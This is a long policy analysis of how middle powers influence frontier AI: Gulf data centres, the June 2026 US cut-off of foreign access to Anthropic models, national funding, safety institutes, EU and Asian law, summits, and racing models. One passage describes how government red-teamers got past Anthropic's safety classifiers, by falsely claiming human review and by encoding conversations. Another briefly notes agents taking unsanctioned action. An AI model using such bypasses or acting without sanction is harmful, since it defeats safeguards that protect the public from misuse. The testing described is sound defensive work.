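Losing a data centre would be expensive, but it would also slow AI development. An attack on an American lab's computers could lead to catastrophe if it drew the United States into a larger war. Iran seems to have chosen its targets because they were American, so the attacks are weak evidence about whether a government would bomb a data centre to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence. They do show that governments will treat data centres as targets. Putting AI computers inside mountains would also make them harder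 for foreign inspectors to monitor, or for anyone to shut down by force.

### Chips in authoritarian hands

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are monarchies without competitive national elections, and both have spied on their critics. A foreign official told the CSIS researchers that Sheikh Tahnoun expects AI to be able to do any human job soon. A ruler who believes this has a reason to want AI that can replace soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. The July rule lets the Emirati armed forces receive advanced chips without a licence. G42's planned share of 100,000 chips a year would, after one year, give it about forty times the capacity of Britain's Isambard-AI.

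One reply is that American companies will control most of the campus and can refuse to serve abusive customers. Another is that Gulf governments would otherwise turn to China, which would attach fewer conditions. The second argument is weak for now because Huawei makes so little AI compute and Chinese companies want most of it themselves. Chinese open-weight models are a better substitute than Chinese chips. Gulf police forces could already run one on a modest number of processors, so refusing to build a large campus would do little to prevent ordinary surveillance.

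The campus matters more for rarer dangers, such as the UAE seizing it in a crisis and using its chips to train or run a powerful model. The UAE would lose spare parts, software support and future deliveries, and G42 doesn't have a frontier lab's research knowledge. But a government that expected AI to bring permanent power might accept those losses. American ownership of G42 would give Washington a legal claim to the chips, but Emirati soldiers would still control access to the campus.

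### More compute for American labs

People who want frontier AI to slow down object to Stargate UAE even if it is perfectly secure, because it would give OpenAI more compute. That compute would add to the world's total mainly if electricity is scarcer than chips. The complete campus would have almost a third as much power capacity as the 99 large AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, which total 15.7 gigawatts.

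Supporters reply that extra American compute helps the United States stay ahead of China, and that much of the campus is for serving users in the region. A longer lead could give American labs time for safety work, but only if they chose to use it that way. Serving users from Abu Dhabi could also add to research capacity, since each chip used there to answer questions could free one in Texas for experiments.

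Gulf investment may speed up American labs more than data centres in the Gulf do. The UAE has promised to match its data-centre investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure, so even if Iran delayed a site in the UAE for years, the project would still bring funding for new capacity in the United States. Few other investors can commit tens of billions of dollars to data centres, and the Emirati fund MGX could continue to do so even if Stargate UAE never opened.

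## The June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to US models

The UAE's concessions to Washington did not protect it in June 2026, when the US government barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. The order lasted 18 days and made no exception for allies. It is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how middle powers respond to exclusion, because they neither chose it nor controlled its timing. But it affected every foreign country at once, so there is no unaffected country to compare them with.

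### Eighteen days

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives it to about 50 partners |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted organisations |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both new models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
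| 26 June | Over 100 American companies and agencies get Mythos 5 back; OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 to approved customers |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the order, and access returns the next day |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone |

Mythos is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic first gave it only to organisations that look after important software. The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws with it, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reports that the organisations added in June were in countries friendly to the United States, including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for public use.

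The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, as Brookings explains, so it disabled both models for all customers. A briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

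Allies lost less than many of them said at the time. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, and Fable had been public for only three days, so most users could go back to what they had used the week before. American customers lost the new models too. The only period when American organisations had Mythos 5 and allied ones did not was between 26 and 30 June.

The limits on GPT-5.6 were different because they also applied to Americans. OpenAI said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Customers needed government clearance, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026). Winter-Levy writes that the administration appeared to strong-arm the company. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government approved a general release on 7 July.

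### The government's reason and Anthropic's account

The administration said it feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, which means getting around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with an attack (Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that the danger was serious. The government's letter gave no details, and officials had described the evidence only orally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Testers from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours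 on Fable's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in calling the problem small, and the government never published a case detailed enough for outsiders to check. Still, a ban based on nationality is a strange response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. The government may have used export law because it was the quickest tool available.

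Politics may also have played a part. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some experts saw the June order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by calling Mythos too dangerous for general release. An allied government could respond to a security concern by improving its own security, but it can do little about a dispute between the White House and an American company.

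The end of the order only partly restored the old arrangement. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities early access to future models for testing, and the Commerce Department can restrict foreign access again whenever it chooses, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

### Asking for access back

The quickest response was to ask Washington for an exception. On 15 June, as the G7 summit opened in Evian, representatives of several member countries raised a "trusted partners" scheme with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The scheme would have let allied countries or companies use the best American models, partly to strengthen their defences against Chinese hackers. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes the talks as exploratory, with nothing agreed.

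*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reports that the European Commission avoided making a fuss and pushed for closer cooperation. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, did ask Washington to avoid "discriminatory" measures, according to AI Directory. After the order ended, a spokesman said the Commission wanted to step up its talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos and already had OpenAI's cybersecurity model. The UAE's assistant foreign minister, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in designing the controls.

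Nine days before the order, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that siding with a superpower would not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. The warning proved correct when Japan, South Korea and the UK, all members of Pax Silica, got no exemption. The EU joined Pax Silica while the order was still in force.

Washington has commercial reasons to keep allies as customers. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes a programme that offers selected groups of American companies financing and easier export licences to sell AI abroad. If allies had a guarantee of access they trusted, they would have less reason to pay for rival models. However, a guarantee would also give more people access to very capable models, so its effect on misuse would depend on how well each partner controlled that access.

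### Building at home

Many European politicians wanted their own models. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the cut-off a wake-up call, and the British MP Al Carns said hospitals and researchers had suddenly lost Fable. Nolan (2026) collects several such reactions in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Politicians can make these statements without committing any money, so budgets are better evidence of how much they want their own models.

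| | Under way before 12 June | New after 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | C$2 billion compute strategy; AI for All strategy | Up to C$1.6 billion for Cohere; support for 500 megawatts of compute |
| EU | €422 billion investment target; gigafactory plan | Call for gigafactory bids |
| South Korea | Contest to build a national model | Proposed 4.7 trillion won frontier project |
| UK | £500 million Sovereign AI fund | £60 million more for the fund; £415 million for security |

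The EU's plans predate the order, although its figures are the easiest to mistake for a response to it. The Commission set its €422 billion target on 3 June, nine days before the order, as part of a package that would also triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It has not yet said where all the money will come from. In July it called for gigafactory bids under a plan it had announced in early 2025.

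Mistral was also raising money at the time. Three days after the order, Semafor's *White House Anthropic block set to dominate G7* reported that the company was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $23 billion. The deal closed in September at more than €21 billion, or roughly $24 billion. This small increase is weak evidence that the cut-off made investors keener on a European alternative.

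South Korea is the strongest candidate for a new frontier competitor. But its officials already wanted a larger project after the April preview of Mythos, and the chip boom had given them money for it, so they might well have proposed a similar one without the June order.

The October package from Britain's new government gave about seven times as much to security as to the Sovereign AI fund. Japan's case is harder to classify. It had sought access to Mythos before the order, and Japanese organisations received access in June. Noetra's models are for robots and would not replace Mythos.

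### Canada's money

Canada made the clearest new decision. On 29 October it promised to buy a stake of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, the Toronto company that builds AI for businesses and governments, nearly seven times the C$240 million it had offered Cohere in 2024. The government will pay in stages, and in return Cohere must keep its headquarters in Canada, spend at least C$1.7 billion on additional computing infrastructure there by 2030, and continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, 2026).

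The purchase probably won't put Cohere at the frontier. C$1.7 billion is about US$1.2 billion, less than a third of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research and training compute in 2025. Cohere had also begun to grow before the order, announcing a merger with the German developer Aleph Alpha in April (Karadeglija 2026, *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*). But the purchase makes the Canadian government a part-owner of a company whose models Canada's safety institute may have to criticise.

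A week later the federal budget promised Canadian AI companies access to 500 megawatts of compute. Developers need large, reliable customers before lenders will finance a data centre, and small start-ups can't commit to buying enough compute, so the government plans to guarantee that someone will buy it. Nichols (2026), in *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*, puts the country's existing AI capacity at 300 megawatts.

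At the chip density planned for the first phase of Stargate UAE, 500 megawatts would power the equivalent of about 630,000 H100s, more than a third of OpenAI's capacity in 2025. This could be a bigger step than the Cohere purchase, but many companies would share it, and it may take years to build. Private American spending is still much larger. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*, Meta alone has committed C$13 billion to one data centre in Alberta.

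### Chinese open-weight models

None of the governments above presented Chinese models as its answer to the order. At the G7, President Macron wanted democracies to set standards, partly to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes. Fortune (2026) describes participants at the summit as already anxious about dependence on Chinese supply chains. Replacing American AI with Chinese AI would have reduced their dependence on the US but increased their dependence on China.

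Companies may have behaved differently, and a modest move to Chinese models could easily have gone unnoticed. But the order gave them little reason to move, because older American models still worked and Fable came back within three weeks. A cut-off that covered every recent American model would be a much stronger test of this option, since the best free replacement would be Chinese.

### Carney's coalition

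Canadian prime minister Mark Carney had been urging middle powers to work together since January. At Davos he said they shouldn't have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning the two superpowers and the giant cloud companies. His method is "variable geometry", in which different groups of countries cooperate on different problems. In early June, before the order, Canada announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). On 4 June it launched AI for All, a $2.3 billion strategy that included a national supercomputer (The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*).

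Carney discussed AI with Macron for 45 minutes on the evening of the order. Two days later he told reporters that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they didn't "build out and diversify". Gillies and Ma (2026) add, in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, that he connected this to Canada's wider effort to depend less on the United States, which buys more than 70% of its exports.

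He did not break with Washington. When Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for an American-led AI coalition at the G7, Canada agreed (The Next Web, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Through the autumn he added other partners. Canada renewed its AI security partnership with Britain on 13 October. On 30 October it launched an "Alliance for the Future" with the EU and joined Europe's shared supercomputing programme (Prime Minister of Canada, *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future*, 2026). In early November his AI minister went to Berlin for talks on AI sovereignty, and on 9 November Canada joined the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety.

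So far this has produced agreements but little computing power. The supercomputing programme gives Canadian researchers access to JUPITER, a German machine with about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. JUPITER has about a seventieth of OpenAI's 2025 capacity, and Canadians will share it with researchers from across Europe. Carney's agreements fall well short of a June proposal by Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, for the EU, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK to pool their compute in a consortium.

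Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, argues that Carney's approach is mistaken because private companies now hold the power he wants states to share. The cut-off is some evidence against this, since a government letter made one of the world's most valuable companies withdraw its best products within hours. Newman's argument is stronger for the middle powers, which have no comparable power over a frontier lab.

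### Does exclusion produce competitors?

Some governments would have spent more on domestic AI even without the order. On the morning of 12 June, hours before it arrived, Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues (2026) published a survey of government AI strategies on three continents. They found that governments were already determined not to let Washington and Beijing decide the future alone. American tariffs and Trump's demand for Greenland had given allies other reasons to want independence, and Mythos had frightened governments in April. Simply comparing budgets before and after June would therefore overstate the order's effect.

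Canada and Britain both lost access to the same models for the same 18 days. Canada then bought into a developer, while Britain put most of its new money into defences. Canada was in a bitter trade dispute with the United States, and Britain had an institute that the labs already trusted with early access. From this limited comparison, a government's response to exclusion seems to depend heavily on what else it fears from Washington and what it already has to bargain with.

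The evidence so far also over-represents quick, cheap responses. A diplomat can ask for an exemption in one meeting, but a new lab needs chips, staff and years of failed experiments. A new frontier lab could not have appeared by December 2026, so the absence of one is very weak evidence about whether the cut-off will lead to any.

A longer cut-off would give governments a stronger motive to build their own models, but it would also deprive their developers of strong models to learn from and use in research. Eighteen days without two models was too short to show which effect is larger. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggests that the order may be followed by others, and Winter-Levy expects restrictions to tighten if AI progress speeds up.

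The order probably made governments more willing to pay for a fallback. A fallback only has to be good enough to keep hospitals and ministries running, so it puts much less pressure on the leading labs than a competitor would. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford, whom Nolan interviewed, recommends for similar reasons that Europe build smaller, more efficient models. She doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of an all-out race.

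## The record of safety institutes, laws and summits

Several middle powers have tried directly to make American models such as Claude and GPT safer, which a national fallback model does not do. They have tested the models, passed laws that cover them and persuaded their developers to sign commitments. Much of this is documented, so it is often possible to check what a company agreed to do and whether it did it. It is harder to tell whether the company would have done the same thing anyway.

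### What British testers found

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. The institute and its American counterpart together tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. Rachovitsa describes the British institute in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* as the only well-resourced body of its kind.

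The clearest record of government testing leading to a fix comes from 2025. Anthropic let British and American government testers attack its classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations with Claude for dangerous requests. The testers found that a user could get past an early version by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the request, and Anthropic patched the flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many harmful requests, by encoding the conversation so that the classifiers didn't recognise it. Anthropic wrote that September that it had redesigned its safeguards in response, instead of only blocking that method. OpenAI reported in the same month that the British team had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and that some had led to engineering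 changes.

Both accounts come from the companies, which like to be seen cooperating. But a company gains little by inventing a serious flaw in its own safeguards, so British testing has probably made some models harder to misuse. Britain can't take all the credit, because American officials did part of the work and the companies might have found some of the flaws themselves.

The institute's lack of legal powers has mattered at least once. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and later told Time magazine that it had given the institute access only after the release. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise it made at the Seoul summit. Google denied this, but no official could have punished it even if the accusation were true. Companies also influence what outsiders learn from other evaluators. The MP Liam Byrne complained to the prime minister in November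 2026 that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

Even with legal powers, the institute could not be sure that a model is safe. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter of 29 November to the prime minister from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell. They wrote that there is no known way to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and they saw no reliable evidence that current techniques would keep more capable systems safe. Testers can prove that a safeguard fails by breaking it, but the model may still be dangerous if they can't break it.

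Rachovitsa argues that the institute has focused only on security since it changed its name in February 2025, and that Britain and the United States are erasing the vocabulary of AI safety. The argument seems right about bias and inequality, which the institute removed from its public materials, but it is less convincing about loss of control, the subject of the November letter and of the institute's July report on agents that took unsanctioned action.

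### The network of institutes

In November 2024, ten members, including the United States, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, launched an international network of safety institutes to compare methods and run tests together.

In a 2025 joint exercise led by Singapore, testers from nine members evaluated two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to break the safeguards. Another AI model judged the answers, and people checked them. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the AI judge's reliability also varied. A good safety score in English therefore isn't enough for a country whose people will use the model in another language.

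The testers didn't need permission, because anyone could download the models. But neither model was at the frontier. The exercise produced advice on how to test models, but it didn't require the developers to change anything.

The United States took part in neither this exercise nor the next one, according to Rachovitsa. It had also joined Britain in proposing a new name for the network, which the other members at first rejected. The director of South Korea's institute said in response to the new American and British policies that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American absence matters more than the name, because most of the labs whose models the network wants to test are in the United States.

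Singapore also hosted a meeting of researchers in April 2025, where more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China, drew up the Singapore Consensus. This list of research priorities covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release. The list is not binding, and it is hard to tell whether any lab changed its research because of it. Its main value is probably that American and Chinese scientists could agree on technical problems while their governments agreed on very little.

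### European law

The EU's AI Act is the strongest tool any middle power has for influencing American labs. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to businesses that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The law presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

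A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet these duties. Signatories to its safety chapter must write a safety framework and always consider four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must send a report on each new model to the Commission's AI Office and normally have to use independent evaluators. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

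OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. Meta refused, though it still has to obey the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It had published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and missed its own deadline for finishing it, but published a full version within weeks of signing. The timing suggests that the code had some effect on xAI.

The code's effect on Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to see, because both had safety frameworks and were publishing test results before it existed. The reports to the AI Office are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with what the companies were already doing.

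California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but its threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher than the European one. Most of this year's Claude models could therefore be exempt from California's duties for individual models but still subject to the European ones. A company that trains one model above California's threshold must publish a framework there, but European officials are likely to get reports on more of its models.

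The Commission has only been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, order a company to withdraw a model from the European market and impose fines. Four months is too short to judge how it will use these powers. Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission took almost two years to fine the social network X after opening formal proceedings.

### Korean and Japanese law

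South Korea and Japan chose lighter rules.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Japan's AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect since | August 2025 for general-purpose models | January 2026 | 2025 |
| Threshold for extra safety duties | 10^25 training operations | 10^26, plus other criteria | None |
| Main safety duties | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents, protect weights | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents | Cooperate with government policy |
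| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | 30 million won (about $22,000) | None |

For a company with a turnover of $100 billion, the largest European fine would be more than 100,000 times the Korean one. The Korean government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea, which gives officials a local contact, but the law is unlikely to affect how an American lab trains its models.

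The law could matter more within South Korea. The country's own frontier project could cross the law's threshold, so the ministry paying for the model may also have to regulate it.

Japan's law lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but relies on them to cooperate. Japan has had more international influence through the Hiroshima AI Process, which it launched as G7 chair in 2023 and which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD now collects voluntary reports from companies on how they follow the code, which outsiders can use to compare them. Rachovitsa notes that many of the first companies to report had also made promises at the Seoul summit.

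### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was about the dangers of advanced models. The 29 signatories of its declaration, including the United States, China and the EU, promised to study the risks together but put no duties on companies. The summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, and the British and American governments announced safety institutes around the time of the meeting. The United States might have founded its institute anyway, since President Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days earlier.

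The Seoul summit in May 2024 had a more direct effect on companies. Sixteen of them, from the United States, China, France, South Korea and elsewhere, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. Each company would define its own intolerable level of risk, and promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks of this kind. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Cohere, G42 and xAI published theirs in early February 2025, shortly before or during the Paris summit, although xAI's was only a draft. The summit deadline was probably the reason, since all six published within about a week of it. Mistral, a French company, didn't publish one in time, which was awkward for the French hosts.

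The companies decide for themselves what counts as intolerable, and can change their minds. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. A promise like this should help a company resist the pressure to race, but that pressure can also cause the promise to fail.

France called its event the AI Action Summit and used it to announce the €109 billion of private investment described earlier. About sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the audience that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* concluded that the appetite for significant regulation had waned.

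India went further in the same direction with its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than eighty countries, this time including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on spreading the benefits of AI. Companies voluntarily promised to share data on how people use their models and to test them in more languages. Indian ministers celebrated about $250 billion in infrastructure pledges. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the summit that the US totally rejected global governance of AI. Safety campaigners held their own discussion in the city. Its organiser, Nicolas Miailhe, opened by saying that the race had moved beyond theory and that billions, perhaps trillions, of dollars were now going into advancing frontier AI (dig.watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*).

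The choice of hosts helps to explain the change. France and India both wanted data centres and national AI companies, and a government trying to attract investors has little reason to focus its summit on extinction risk. A new American president and a wider worry in Europe about falling behind also contributed. Even so, hosting compute can weaken a middle power's role as a convener of safety talks.

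### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Governments returned to AI safety in the autumn of 2026. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human control of the most advanced AI systems. France was not among the first signatories, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Two days later, the UN Security Council discussed AI. At the General Assembly, President Trump said he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence". Hours later, Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could draw up global standards (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

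Trump then obtained a voluntary accord on superintelligence from six companies, signed at the White House on 29 September (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and reports that they agreed to four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits and board scrutiny. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) calls the accord "morally binding", and the White House is considering whether to give it legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical and summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

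President Macron hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November.

| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | United States | Six at first: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain |
| Companies | Six, including Google, Meta and xAI | Ten at first, including Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face |
| In both | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic |
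| Outside checks | External audits | Independent evaluation where appropriate and proportionate |
| Legal force | None, though the White House may add it | None |

A day later, the list of signatories in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI. This version lists verification among the urgent priorities, while the one in Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) does not.

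In the Paris text, developers promise to have ways of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. This matters because a company may use its most powerful model internally for months before releasing it. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents, including failures to control an AI system.

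Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, points out that the Paris Call sets no shared limit on risk. Two companies could test the same dangerous ability, get the same result and make opposite decisions without either breaking its commitments. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

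Both documents are voluntary, but the companies have more reason to fear the US government, which can deny them contracts and export permission and made Anthropic withdraw two models in June. France can't do anything comparable. US power may not help safety much, however, because the present administration doesn't seem keen to use it for that purpose. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

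Although Google is absent from the Paris list, by early December it had signed the Dumfries House Principles, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, drafted these ten principles for "human-centred" AI after King Charles invited developers to a meeting in Scotland (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Companies seem willing to sign general principles, so a long list of signatures is weak evidence that they have accepted a real constraint.

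### Britain's year at the G20

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera). The G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, is the obvious place for the major powers to negotiate it.

Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails for it. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham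 has offered the institute's help to other countries.

Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use the G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs the United States and China on board. Both are G20 members, which is the group's main advantage over the Paris Call. Britain also has testers whom the leading labs already trust. Demand for rules may also have grown. Burnham told MPs that some people in the leading labs had said intervention was needed, and that British organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a Chatham House paper from March, suggested that it might take a crisis to make global coordination possible.

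One obstacle is that the G20 works by consensus, so one unwilling member can weaken any text, and Trump has already said that he will resist limits. Another is that Britain is asking others for rules it hasn't adopted itself. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

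The third guardrail would make the most difference. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside the labs, where they could see models during training and internal use. A compact without something like this could probably win American and Chinese signatures, as the New Delhi declaration did, but it would add little to what companies have already promised.

### Does regulation from abroad still work?

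Anton Leicht thinks most of this effort is a mistake. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's code is an effective tool. But he expects that if a rule became truly burdensome, a frontier lab would ask the US government to help it escape the rule, and the Europeans would give way. He also doubts that the code reveals enough beyond what California already requires to justify the effort.

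He argues that foreign regulation works best when it draws little political attention, because mid-level officials can agree on technical rules and companies can get used to them before politicians notice. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, may have succeeded this way. AI is now too prominent for that, and the US government watches closely for foreign rules that bind American companies. There is some evidence for this in its decision to bar Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most associated with the Digital Services Act, from entering the country after the EU fined X in December 2025.

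Leicht also argues that the attempt does harm. American opponents can describe safety measures as European or globalist, and campaigners who ask a government to spend its bargaining power for the good of the world lose influence at home. He would rather these campaigners worked on defences against misuse and on helping their countries cope with AI. He regards a coalition to force the great powers to stop building superintelligence as politically impossible.

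Outsiders have influenced American labs, which contradicts the strongest version of his view. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards after British and American testers broke them, and several companies wrote safety frameworks to meet a deadline set in Seoul. Foreign regulators could also still change products well after AI had become a prominent political issue. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real people, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. X restricted the image feature within days. California was also investigating, so the change can't be credited to foreign governments alone.

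Leicht could reply that his argument is about attempts to control how labs develop frontier models, while Grok's image editor is a matter of deployment. The redesigned classifiers are a better counterexample, since they reduce the chance that someone gets help with a biological weapon, but Anthropic had invited the testers and wanted the flaws fixed. The frameworks are the best counterexample, because they are supposed to stop a company from developing a model that is too dangerous. However, no lab is publicly known to have abandoned or delayed a training run because a middle power asked it to.

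The evidence therefore supports Leicht on the pace of AI development but counts against him on safeguards and disclosure. It also suggests that a middle power has more influence when it offers labs something they want, such as skilled testers, than when it threatens them. The Commission's new powers could change that, but only if it is willing to use them against a company the White House supports. Leicht assumes that a lab facing a serious rule will ask Washington for protection, but some of the lab leaders who told Burnham that intervention was needed might not ask, if they meant what they said.

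## Formal models of what another competitor does to safety

Testing and regulation act on existing frontier labs, whereas a middle power that built its own frontier model would add a competitor. Nobody could observe how OpenAI or Google would have behaved without that competitor, so economists and political scientists use mathematical models in which they can change the number of competitors and hold everything else fixed. In most of these models, an extra competitor makes catastrophe more likely, but usually because the newcomer is as strong as the existing labs.

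### Capability minus safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out an early model in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016. A number of teams, n, race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score wins, where

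score = c − s.

Safety counts against a team because precautions slow it down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

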